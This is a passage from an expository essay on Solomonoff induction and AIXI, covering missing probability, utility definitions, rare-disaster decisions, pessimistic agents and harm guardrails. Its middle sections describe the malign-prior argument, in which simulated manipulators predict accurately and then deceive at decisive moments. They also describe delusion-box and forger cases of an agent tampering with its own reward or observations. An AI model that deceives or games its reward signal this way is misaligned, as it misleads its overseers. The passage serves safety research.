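Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the gap tends to match a real chance of dying, and there is some reason to doubt it. A program stops because of its own code, which may have nothing to do with the agent's body. Another program could describe the destruction of the agent's hardware and keep printing a blank screen forever. The 10% gap in the walker's forecast is therefore unlikely to match her chance of dying before the evening.

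### Rescaling it away

Solomonoff's own remedy was to divide the probability of each possible next symbol by their total:

M_norm(a | x) = M(xa) / Σ M(xb)

where the sum runs over all the possible next symbols b. The rescaled prior never gives a string less probability than M does. It therefore keeps dominance, and Leike and Hutter conclude that it predicts just as well. *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity* adds that rescaling can make convergence either faster or slower. Rescaling is also what lets the predictor learn the town's rule that evenings repeat mornings.

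But there is more than one way to rescale. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weights. The first gives rain 10% and a dry day 10%, leaving 80% missing. The second gives a dry day 100%. Their mixture gives rain 5% and a dry day 55%. Rescaling the mixture makes the chance of rain 8.3%, so the walker wears sunglasses. If she rescales each hypothesis before mixing them, the chance of rain is 25% and she takes the umbrella. Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to share out the missing probability. Rescaling would also be dangerous if the missing probability were a risk of death, because it would remove that risk from the calculation.

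### The gap as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter propose interpreting the gap as probability that the prior has failed to assign. A prior ν with gaps then represents a credal set, a set of probability distributions used when the evidence does not single one out. The set contains every proper distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as ν does. The walker's credal set contains every distribution that puts the chance of rain anywhere from 5% to 15%.

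To evaluate an option they use the Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet published in 1954. For a utility u that is never negative, it is

∮ u dν = ∫ ν(u ≥ b) db

with b running from 0 upwards. For each level b, the formula takes the probability that ν assigns to getting a utility of at least b, and then adds up these probabilities over all levels. If ν has no gaps, the result is the ordinary expected utility. With the umbrella, the walker gets at least 0.7 in any weather, which contributes 0.7 × 1. She reaches the levels between 0.7 and 0.9 only on a dry day, so they contribute 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.17. The total is 0.87, as in the table.

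The table's figure, which came from assuming the worst, matches the Choquet integral because of a theorem by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. The theorem implies that, for priors of this kind and bounded utilities, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the credal set gives. An agent that maximises it therefore picks the option with the highest worst-case expected utility.

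### A risky action

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the difference with an agent that chooses between two actions at every step. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the interaction ends before the agent receives it. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t), and the weights sum to 1.

Always taking action 1 is worth 1. An agent that always takes action 2 is still there to collect its payment at step t with probability 2^(−t). If the gap is an ending, the value of this policy is

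Σ 2 × 2^(−t) × 2^(−t) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

so the safe policy wins.

If we treat the gap as ignorance and 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every later step. The agent therefore gets at least 1 per step, worth 1 in total. It also gets an extra 1 at step t with probability 2^(−t), which adds 1/3. The Choquet value of the risky policy is then 4/3, which reverses the ranking.

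| Rule for the gap | Safe policy | Risky policy | Safe, all rewards lowered by 3 | Risky, all rewards lowered by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ending | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |

Lowering every reward by 3 changes the choice only if the missing probability is treated as death, because death keeps its value of zero while the values of all other outcomes fall. Under the other two rules, each policy's value falls by exactly 3.

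The ignorance rule depends instead on which rewards count as possible. If the lowest possible reward is m, the risky policy is worth 2/3 + 2m/3, which beats the safe policy only when m is above 1/2. With m = 0, its value is 2/3 again. Wyeth and Hutter prove more generally that if rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the Choquet integral of the total discounted reward equals AIXI's standard value. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards can thus change the agent's choice even if no action ever yields that reward.

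### AIXI with other utility functions

Once there is a rule for handling the missing probability, the reward sum in AIXI's formula can be replaced by other utilities. Wyeth and Hutter let utility be any continuous function of the whole history of actions and percepts, including histories that end. Continuity means that what happens far enough in the future makes very little difference to utility. They state that an optimal policy always exists for such utilities.

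Without continuity, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Pressing one step later is always worth more, so no policy is best, and an agent that always waits gets nothing.

The other main result, on computability, is that if a program can approximate both the prior and a continuous, non-negative utility from below, it can also approximate the Choquet value of the best policy from below. This can fail if endings have utilities of their own. The probability that a history stops at exactly x is M(x) − Σ M(xa), and an estimate of it falls whenever the search finds a program that continues past x. If stopping is better than continuing, as it is with negative rewards, the estimated value can fall too.

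The practical gain is modest. Leike and Hutter's approximations to AIXI require only limit computability, so the result does not directly improve them, though it may help show that AIXItl approaches the ideal. Updating on data also often destroys the property. But an agent that chose the best policy at the start has no reason to revise it later, except after histories it assigned probability zero.

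Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and grant that reading the gap as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. Someone ignorant of the weather could instead look for a principled way to rescale the probabilities. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note on the paper, Wyeth describes the paper as an early version without complete proofs and doubts that it is easy to write a utility function that is both safe and useful. The credal reading fits the origin of the gap better than the death reading does, since a program that stops producing output has stopped making predictions, but the case for always assuming the worst is weaker.

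### Rewards and histories

Even with a rule for the missing probability, someone has to specify what utility measures. In standard AIXI it measures a reward signal that arrives with each percept, which gives the agent a motive to tamper with the signal. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, recounts an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists and works, and r its average reward without the box. Using the box is worth at least P, because a working box always shows a reward of 1. Not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). If r is 0.6, using the box is the better choice once P exceeds 71%, and exploration can raise P that far.

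*Universal agents and utility functions* replaces the reward with a utility for every possible future history, but the agent still judges the world by what reaches its senses. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most questionable assumption in his theorem on unbounded utility, and compares it to caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself.

Suppose the walker has a sick friend abroad and hears from her only by letter. The walker can afford either a doctor, who would cure the friend with probability 0.8, or a forger, who would make sure cheerful letters arrive. Without the doctor, the friend recovers with probability 0.3. Hiring the doctor has expected utility 0.8 either way, but hiring the forger has expected utility 1 if utility depends on the letters and 0.3 if it depends on the friend.

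A history also includes the walker's actions, so she could assign a utility of 0.3 to "paid the forger, received cheerful letters". Mennen (2012) objects in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* that such a list of penalties would have to be perfect, because the agent would exploit any trick its designer had overlooked.

### Utility over worlds

Mennen proposes making utility a function of the program that runs the world, together with the agent's actions. AIXI's formula already contains a sum over programs, hidden inside ξ. He moves the rewards inside that sum and then replaces them with a utility U, so that each possible future contributes

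Σ 2^(−length of q) · U(q, actions)

where the sum covers the programs q that produce its observations. To find U, one works out everything that happens in program q, including what the agent never sees, and judges how good it is. A program in which the friend is ill and a forger writes the letters then has a low utility, however cheerful the letters are. Mennen concludes that the agent has no reason to deceive itself. He assumes that U is bounded.

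But a program gains weight by predicting observations, and it can predict the letters without containing anything that resembles a friend. Suppose a 30-bit program simulates the friend's whole life, while a 28-bit program computes only the letters, and both always make the same predictions about what the walker will observe. The shorter program starts with four times the weight of the longer one and still has four times the weight after a thousand letters, because both assign each letter the same probability. In another programming language, the program that simulates the friend could have the advantage, and no evidence would correct that either. The convergence theorems don't help, because they concern only observations. The problem is worse if the true world is outside the class, because the agent then applies U only to approximations that fit its observations, and these may be wrong about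 the things it values.

Hibbard proposes that the agent first learn a model and then search it for structures that match its designer's description of what to value. The designer writes this description in advance and might include, for example, a person's name, address and photographs. In his first example, the world consists of three yes-or-no variables that follow a fixed pattern, with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent sees two of them and gets utility for matching the third. It could overwrite what it sees but doesn't, because its guesses about the third variable would get worse without new observations. In a world without slips, it would no longer have this reason to keep observing once it had learned the pattern.

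Hibbard gives examples but no general proof, and he accepts that the method will not work in arbitrary environments. If nothing in the model matches the description, the agent fails or has to keep searching. He also uses only the most probable model, which gives up the averaging over models that led the walker to take an umbrella after two rainy days.

A description may also stop matching when the agent replaces its model with a better one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that is trained in classical physics and aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the motion of atoms. When it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has an obvious meaning. Utility over percepts avoids this problem because the set of possible percepts stays the same, but de Blanc rejects it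 because a reward is only a proxy for changes in the world.

He suggests translating the old utility into the new model. His method searches for a map from the new states to the old ones, and another map back, that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. Each new state then gets the average utility of the old states it corresponds to. He tests this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions and discovers that there are five. The best map his program found matches the new ends to the old ends, the new second position to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It splits the new middle position about equally between the old second and third. The agent therefore still goes to the right-hand end. If its goal had been the old third position, the new fourth position would have a utility of 1 and the new middle position about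 0.5.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It handles only models with finitely many states and is too slow for large ones. A user of universal induction would need a translation for every program in the mixture, and many of those programs have infinitely many states.

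## Can it guide a single choice with much at stake?

Suppose the walker has put a limit on her utility, chosen a rule for the missing probability and settled what her utility is about. Until now, her mistakes have led to nothing worse than a wet afternoon or a bad meal. Now she must decide whether to pay for protection against a rare disaster. The loss theorems limit her total loss over a long series of such decisions, but they guarantee very little about any one of them.

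### What the bound allows when disasters are rare

Suppose the precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10,000. If the chance of disaster is p, the expected loss without the precaution is 10,000p, so the precaution is worth taking when p is above 1/10,000. If the true chance is 2/10,000 but the universal mixture assigns it 0.5/10,000, the walker expects to lose only 0.5 without the precaution and declines it. Her true expected loss is 2, twice the price of the precaution.

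This mistake hardly shows in the divergence between the two forecasts:

d = 0.0002 · ln(0.0002 / 0.00005) + 0.9998 · ln(0.9998 / 0.99995) ≈ 0.000127

The unit is the nat, the counterpart of the bit for natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.693 nats, so if μ has a complexity of 100 bits, the convergence theorem limits the total expected divergence to 69.3 nats. Dividing 69.3 by 0.000127 gives roughly 540,000, so the theorem is compatible with about 540,000 wrong decisions of this kind. At one a day, these decisions would take almost 1,500 years and include about 109 disasters.

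The bound allows this many wrong decisions but does not predict them. The mixture could be wrong for that long only if a hypothesis with the lower risk started with nearly all the weight and everything closer to the truth started about 100 bits behind. A constant risk of 2/10,000 takes far fewer than 100 bits to describe. If it takes 20 bits, the limit falls to about 109,000 wrong decisions. A complexity of 100 bits is more plausible when the risk depends on complicated circumstances.

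The number of wrong decisions allowed depends heavily on the error measure. Hutter's limit on the total squared error, also 69.3, would allow about 1.5 billion. A gap of 1.5/10,000 adds the same small squared error wherever it occurs, whereas the divergence also reflects the ratio between the probabilities, and here the estimate is four times too low.

For the first decision, dominance guarantees only that the estimate is at least 2^(−100) times the true chance, which gives a lower bound of about 1.6 × 10^(−34). The walker would buy the precaution only if the estimate were above 10^(−4).

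### Why any learner would struggle

Part of the difficulty would arise even without universal induction. If the chance of disaster in each round is 2/10,000, the probability of 10,000 rounds without one is 13.5%. If the chance is 0.5/10,000, that probability is 61%. So 10,000 quiet rounds shift the odds toward the lower risk by a factor of only 4.5. To reject a risk of 1/10,000 or more at the usual 95% level, a statistician would need about 30,000 rounds without a disaster.

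The walker also has to find out what would have happened without the precaution. If she boils her drinking water every day, she may never learn whether it was contaminated. She is then like the diner who never tries the bistro, except that drinking the water unboiled could kill her.

With so little evidence, the prior has a large influence. Suppose she considers only the two risks already mentioned, 0.5/10,000 and 2/10,000. The average forecast is above her threshold when the higher risk has more than a third of the weight. If both programs are equally long, she buys the precaution. If the program for the higher risk is two bits longer, its weight is 1/5 and the forecast is 0.8/10,000, so she doesn't buy it. A single disaster would multiply the odds on the higher risk by four, enough to make her buy the precaution, but only after she had lost 10,000.

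She may not live to use that lesson. If the disaster is fatal and she never takes the precaution, she has a 63% chance of dying within 5,000 rounds. Almost all of the 540,000 wrong decisions in the calculation would come after her death.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, write that they know of no finite performance bounds for agents in general environments, except bounds on errors in predicting the results of the agent's own policy. Regret can't be bounded in such environments because they may contain traps. Whichever action an agent tries first, there is an environment in which that action is irreversible and ruinous while every other action is safe.

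### Reasoning agents inside the hypotheses

The errors discussed so far come from ignorance. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the universal prior's forecasts might also be biased on purpose, and that the bias would appear in exactly the decisions that matter most. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

M penalises long programs but not slow ones. A program could predict what the walker will see by simulating her town, the whole Earth or the whole universe. The program that simulates the universe may be the shortest, because the universe may have had a much simpler starting state than the Earth. Another universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours, might be simpler still.

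The argument therefore works only if some simple universes produce intelligent life. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes would be enough to specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a method of reading output from the grid. He considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. By comparison, someone making an important decision with M would have at least a million bytes of data.

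If the inhabitants discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that their actions affect the forecasts of anyone who uses M. Some may want to influence those people's decisions, perhaps to spread their own values. They would look for the places a short program would most naturally read its output from, such as one cell sampled at regular intervals, and make the desired string of bits appear there.

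To keep any weight, they must first predict the walker's observations correctly. Xu argues that they have an advantage over a program that only follows the laws of physics, because they can concentrate on the cases they care about. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a reference machine that suits them, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Ignoring everything else would gain them a factor of between a billion and a trillion, equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits. The program that follows physics also needs bits to specify where in the universe the walker's eyes are.

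The inhabitants then wait until their predictions have matched everything she has seen, and change one prediction to get her to do what they want.

How much weight the manipulators need depends on whether they want her to take the precaution or skip it. If the honest forecast of disaster is 2/10,000, they need more than half the weight to bring it below 1/10,000 so that she skips the precaution. But if the honest forecast is close to zero and they predict a certain disaster, a weight of just over 1/10,000 is enough to make her act, so their program can be 13 bits longer than the honest one. She loses only 1 by taking a needless precaution, but the "precaution" could be whatever the manipulators want her to do.

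### How strong is the argument?

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then misleads need not be longer than one that simply predicts correctly, because the deception does not have to be written into it. The program contains only simple physics, and its inhabitants later come up with the plan to deceive.

In *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021), Michael Cohen raises the more technical objection that the inhabitants could not find out which features of their world affect the output. The instructions for writing output are separate from those that run the world, so nothing the inhabitants observe is evidence about the output instructions. If a machine has 80 output instructions and each could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, there are 3^80 (about 10^38) possibilities, and the inhabitants have no reason to favour any of them.

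Christiano replies in the same exchange that the beings inside these programs can try many channels at once, for example by running experiments at unprecedented energies or arranging matter in star-sized clumps. They can fail in most of the programs that contain them, as long as they succeed more often than programs happen to read out the signal of one particular camera on Earth, which is also very unusual. This answers the claim that influence is impossible, but the size of the influence still depends on how common each kind of output rule is, which neither participant can calculate.

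Different groups of manipulators might also cancel one another out. Xu thinks that one simple universe could dominate any given decision, because a program's weight falls so quickly with its length. If groups in 100 universes had equal influence, each group could act with a probability of 1%, or they could all agree to push in the same direction.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, questions whether the inhabitants could predict what a user of M would do. Using M takes enormous computing power, and the malign-prior argument requires that understanding M well enough to control it takes much less. One reply to nostalgebraist is that algorithms for the same problem routinely differ in efficiency. That is true of ordinary problems, but M is incomputable, so the inhabitants would have to know when a rough approximation was good enough.

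Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, moved partway towards Christiano's view. Wyeth had assumed that if M gives significant probability to a possible simulation, its user should too. He changed his mind because M has no built-in assumption that a predictor is computing it. M gives a robot's camera no more prior weight than the inside of a star as the source of its data, so the fact that the data come from a decision-maker needs explaining. A universe of manipulators would explain it, since manipulators would bother to simulate only decision-makers.

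Wyeth still thinks the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. For manipulation to work, the manipulators' universe must be simple and must evolve intelligent life fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time could take too many bits. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes and have ample computing power. The walker's universe must be computable, and she must be able to work out what the manipulators want. The interference hypothesis also loses weight each time an important moment passes normally. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so such moments eventually become rare, though this could take many years.

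None of this makes the prior safe for a single decision, because the prediction bounds limit only the total error. A commenter on Wyeth's post notes that agents inside a program can choose when to make their few false predictions and still stay well within the bound. The argument relies on a series of guesses about civilisations nobody has observed, so assigning a probability to its conclusion would be rash.

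### Is the problem confined to the universal prior?

Xu suggests making the attack harder by choosing the reference machine based on very precise historical data, which the manipulators would find difficult to reproduce. Another possibility is the speed prior, which would give less weight to a program that must first spend time running a whole civilisation. Xu concedes that a universe with fast enough inhabitants might still dominate.

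Vanessa Kosoy, in a review posted below Xu's essay, doubts that such changes would be enough. Kosoy thinks the attack requires only an agent that prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations, and reasons well enough to work out which civilisations might be simulating it. Kosoy gives the example of a being that wizards summon to save their world. The being wonders why it is not a milkmaid or a clump of water instead, concludes that simulators would be especially interested in its point of view, and starts to serve them instead of the wizards.

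Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also removes Solomonoff induction from the argument and attributes much of the problem to asking for a probability when the decision requires an expected value. In his story, humanity asks a truthful prediction machine whether the president will later approve of having gone to war with aliens or of having surrendered to their demands. The machine calculates that it is probably in one of many simulations that take few resources to run and whose makers reward surrender, so it predicts that the president will approve of surrendering.

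Matolcsi observes that a decision matters far more in the real world, where large parts of the universe depend on it, than in a short simulation. Suppose the walker assigns 99% probability to a simulation where the right choice is worth 1, and 1% to a real world where the opposite choice is worth 10,000. The first choice has an expected gain of 0.99 and the second has an expected gain of 100, so she should act as if the world were real.

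This defence works only if her utility depends on what happens in the world and not just on what she observes. A low limit on utility also weakens it by reducing the value of the larger stake. And if the simulators can offer rewards in a vast universe of their own, she faces the problem of Pascal's mugger again.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

A decision-maker who distrusts the average forecast could instead choose the option that does best in the worst plausible case. This rule resembles the credal-set approach to missing probability, but here the worst case is taken over complete hypotheses that remain plausible given the data. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent ranks its models of the world by posterior weight and selects them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a chosen fraction β. It then follows the policy with the highest minimum expected reward over those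 models.

The choice of β can matter more than the pessimism. Suppose the walker's unlabelled pills have a 97% chance of being vitamins and a 3% chance of being poison. Leaving them alone is worth 0.6, while taking one is worth 0.61 if they are vitamins and 0 if they are poison.

| Rule | Value of taking a pill | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.592 | Leave them |
| Pessimism with β = 0.95 | 0.61 | Take one |
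| Pessimism with β = 0.98 | 0 | Leave them |

At 0.95 the pessimist never considers the poison, because the vitamin hypothesis alone meets the threshold. She is therefore bolder than someone who maximises expected utility.

A thoroughly pessimistic agent would explore very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which can be a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its posterior. It lets the mentor choose if the mentor's expected reward in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

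If the true environment and the mentor's true policy both have positive prior weight, the agent's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of consulting the mentor goes to zero. The agent does not aim to imitate the mentor and can earn more. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to pick heads or tails, although heads earns 1 and tails only 1/2. However large β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

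### A guarantee about unprecedented events

The agent's main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, and let μ_E be a copy of the true environment μ in which every reward is zero once E has happened. μ_E uses the same device as the hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, but here it serves as protection.

Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so no evidence can change their relative weight, c_E. If β is high enough, μ_E is always among the models that the agent considers. Any action that brings about E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either prefers something else or hands the decision to the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

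1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. The proof needs w(μ) because the posterior weight of the truth can fall, though the chance that it ever drops to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c.

The theorem applies to any event E that a program within certain limits on time and memory can recognise, as long as the models include every environment within matching limits. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even know what E is.

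For a universal prior, β must be very close to 1. If μ has a complexity of 20 bits and the program for μ_E is 10 bits longer, keeping the risk below 1% requires 1 − β to be about 9 × 10^(−12), so the agent can leave out only about one part in 100 billion of its posterior weight. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first and treating the resulting posterior as the new prior. If that raises the weight of μ to one half, the agent can leave out about five parts in a million.

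The theorem also covers only events E that are determined by the history and the action just chosen. E can be "the walker swallows one of the unlabelled pills" but not "the walker is harmed by a pill that harms one person in 5,000". If the harm shows up only in the next observation, handing the following decision to the mentor satisfies the theorem even though the harm has already happened. The theorem can therefore protect the walker only if E is defined as taking the risk.

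### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, keep the agent's planning separate from the safety check. Their guardrail estimates an upper limit on the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the limit is too high. They compare the problem to consulting a committee of experts when one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct one.

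The simplest version assumes the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm the theory implies, then picks the theory with the largest product. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, this theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true one. They give no way to tell when there are enough data, which limits the result's use for a single decision.

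The version for data that depend on the past holds from the start. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step. The highest probability of harm that any theory in the set gives for an action is then an upper limit on that action's true probability of harm. Like the pessimistic agent's guarantee, this requires the true theory to have positive prior weight.

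If the walker's true theory has a complexity of 20 bits and she wants to be 99% sure, she needs an α below 9.5 × 10^(−9). Her best theory would still fit all her data with an added clause that disaster will follow if she does this today. If the clause takes 20 bits, the new theory has about a millionth of the best theory's weight. That is far more than it needs to stay in the set, and its inclusion raises the limit on the probability of harm to 100%.

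Under another clause, the disaster can follow from buying the precaution instead, so the guardrail blocks the purchase too. The walker would have to wait until a clause describing the day and the action took about 27 bits. Bengio and colleagues list the general problem first among their open questions, noting that simple theories may imply that harmless actions are harmful, however much data there is.

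### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a setting with only 1,024 possible theories. An agent chooses among ten arms of a slot machine, each described by ten yes-or-no features. It is given the features but not which of them add to the average reward. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so seeking a high reward conflicts with safety. Their comparison used 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each.

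One guardrail used the true theory, which no real decision-maker could do. Another used the ordinary Bayesian average of the probability of harm. The cautious guardrail used the highest estimate among the theories in its set. With α close to zero, it blocked nearly everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. The agent died often when α was close to 1, because the guardrail then blocked few actions. At intermediate settings, its results resembled those of the Bayesian average, sometimes worse on both reward and deaths and sometimes better on both.

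The theorem is little help in choosing an intermediate setting. Each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.00005, at the very cautious end of the range. With a large α, the estimates were still too high more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger.

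The threshold for blocking an action also matters. Even the guardrail with the true theory had a high death rate when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. A limit that seems strict for one decision can be reckless when applied to many, because the risk accumulates. If every step carries a 10% risk, the chance of dying within 25 steps is about 93%.

Theories can also differ in how they define harm. One may predict when harm occurs and another when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, the two make the same predictions and data can't separate them. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough α is likely to keep both theories in the set until the records first fail. If the correct theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

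An approximate posterior would bring back the danger of large errors in unusual situations. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the posterior and to search for cautious theories, but they ask how to stop the agent proposing actions from finding loopholes in the estimate.

### What caution costs

Suppose the precaution still costs 1, but the true chance of disaster is only 0.2/10,000. A walker who buys it every time because one surviving theory predicts disaster loses, on average, 0.8 more per round than if she went without it. Over 540,000 rounds that comes to 432,000, not much less than the 540,000 she would lose by wrongly going without it when the chance is 2/10,000.

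Cautious rules can also stop a decision-maker from doing good. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, the pessimistic agent sees no use in bringing about any particular unprecedented event that its models can detect, whether it is the first nuclear war or the first cure for a disease. When only something new will help, the decision falls to the mentor, so the outcome depends on the mentor's judgement.

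In expected-utility theory, high stakes alone don't justify extra caution, because the calculation already includes the loss of 10,000. If ruin is worse than that, the walker should assign it a larger loss. Distrust of the probabilities is a better reason for a cautious rule, and it is justified for rare disasters because their estimated probabilities depend so heavily on the prior.

But worst-case rules depend on the prior too, since it determines which hypotheses are in the set. They also make manipulation easier. If the universal prior contains manipulators, the most cautious decision-maker is the one they could influence with the least weight. Under expected utility, a hypothesis that predicts disaster affects the choice in proportion to its weight, whereas under a worst-case rule it can rule out an action whatever its weight, as long as it is in the set. The strictest guarantees require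 a set that includes hypotheses with a weight of less than one in a hundred million.

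## How does it compare with other ways of predicting and deciding?

Forecasters rarely start from every computable hypothesis, as universal induction does. A statistician who wants to predict rain usually picks a small family of models, puts a prior on it and updates by the same Bayesian rule. Her method is less general, but she can calculate its forecasts.

### Bayesian forecasting with fewer hypotheses

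Suppose the walker assumes one fixed chance of rain after a wet day and another after a dry day. She starts with a uniform prior over each chance and uses the formula (r + 1)/(n + 2) separately for the two kinds of day. Over 1,000 days, 200 of which follow rain, her total logarithmic loss exceeds that of the best fixed pair of chances by at most log₂ 201 + log₂ 801, or about 17 bits.

A forecaster who learns to predict each day's rain from only the previous day's weather is using a short program, so the universal mixture includes her method. If that program is 60 bits long, the mixture's total loss never exceeds hers by more than 60 bits, but her loss can exceed the mixture's by any amount. For example, if it rains every third day, she learns that rain never follows rain, but after a dry day she can't do better than a 50% forecast. She therefore loses about 2/3 of a bit per day forever, while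 a program that counts to three, which the mixture also includes, loses nothing.

Sterkenburg thinks any method that people can run must take this kind of risk. Machine-learning researchers call this the "no free lunch" principle, meaning that the assumptions that make a method succeed on some data make it fail on other data.

If a class leaves out the truth, the hypothesis in it that predicts best can also lead to worse decisions than another would. Suppose the walker considers only her original hypotheses, dry (5% chance of rain) and wet (50%), but the true chance is 20%. The dry hypothesis has an average prediction loss of 0.92 bits per day and the wet one has a loss of 1 bit, so nearly all the weight eventually goes to the dry hypothesis. She then wears sunglasses every day, at an average loss of 0.20. If she had believed the wet hypothesis, which fits the data less well, she would have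 carried an umbrella, at an average loss of only 0.14. Universal induction avoids the problem in this example because a short program can express a 20% chance.

### Minimum description length

Jorma Rissanen proposed the minimum description length principle in 1978. In its simplest form, the forecaster chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) − log₂ P(data | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to describe H, and the second term is the number of bits it takes to describe the data with H's help. This resembles the universal prior's preference for short programs, except that the statistician picks a practical code instead of using Kolmogorov complexity, so she can usually carry out the calculation.

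After two rainy days, the walker's dry hypothesis has a total description length of 3 + 8.6 = 11.6 bits, and the wet one has 10 + 2 = 12 bits. She picks the dry hypothesis, forecasts a 5% chance of rain and wears sunglasses, although she would have taken the umbrella if she had used the mixture of the two hypotheses. After a third rainy day, the totals are 16.0 and 13 bits, and she switches to the wet hypothesis.

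Predicting with a single hypothesis can lead to much more error than predicting with a mixture. Jan Poland and Hutter proved in 2004 that such forecasts still converge if the truth is in the class, but the limit on their total squared error is of order 1/w instead of ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the truth. If the truth takes 20 bits to describe, that is about a million instead of 13.9. When the data involve no chance, a forecaster who always predicts with the shortest program that still fits the data can be wrong once for each program that comes before the true one. There may be about a million of those, whereas the mixture makes at most 20 mistakes.

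Later versions of the method avoid choosing a single hypothesis. One of them, normalised maximum likelihood, minimises the worst-case regret for a given length of data. For a single unknown chance of rain and 1,000 days, its regret is about 5.3 bits on every sequence, whereas the uniform prior's can reach 10 bits. The forecaster has to know in advance how many days there will be.

Choosing a hypothesis by description length has the same weakness as Bayesian updating when the true hypothesis is not among those considered. In the town with a 20% chance of rain, the dry hypothesis gives the shorter description in the long run, so a walker who relies on it gets wet when it rains.

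### Prediction with expert advice

Prediction with expert advice makes no assumption about where the data come from. The forecaster has a pool of experts, which can be people, programs or hypotheses, and tries to do nearly as well as whichever turns out best.

For logarithmic loss, a Bayesian mixture already achieves this. Let p(x) be the probability that one expert gave to the whole sequence x, and let w be that expert's starting weight. The daily losses add up to −log₂ p(x) for the expert and −log₂ ξ(x) for the mixture. By dominance, ξ(x) ≥ w · p(x), and taking logarithms gives

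−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ p(x) − log₂ w

The mixture's regret against that expert is therefore at most −log₂ w on any sequence. With eight equally weighted experts, it never exceeds 3 bits. The proof does not involve a true distribution μ, so the bound holds even if none exists.

Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds whenever any method does. A mixture over all computable forecasters seems to do this, since its total loss stays within a constant of the loss of every method that people could run. But the mixture is not computable, so it is not one of those methods. A finite pool of computable experts gives a weaker guarantee, but one that people can use.

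For other losses, the forecaster needs a different way of updating the weights. A common method is to multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss) after every decision, where the small number η sets the speed of learning. The forecaster then follows an expert chosen at random, with probability proportional to its weight. With N experts and losses between 0 and 1, a well-chosen η keeps the expected regret over n decisions to at most √(n ln N / 2).

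In the town with a 20% chance of rain, the walker can treat her dry and wet hypotheses as two experts and score each by the losses from following its advice. Over 10,000 days, her expected total loss is at most 59 more than the better expert's, so her expected loss averages at most 0.146 per day. The Bayesian who updates on the same two hypotheses ends up losing 0.20 per day.

Hutter notes that bounds for expert advice have the same structure as his own, although the algorithms and proofs are quite different. Unlike his, expert-advice bounds don't require μ to be in the class, but the best expert in the pool may be poor. They also compare the walker's loss with what each expert would have lost on the events that actually occurred. That comparison is fair for umbrellas, since taking one doesn't change the weather, but if her choices affect later events, an expert's choices would have led to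 different events.

### Conformal prediction

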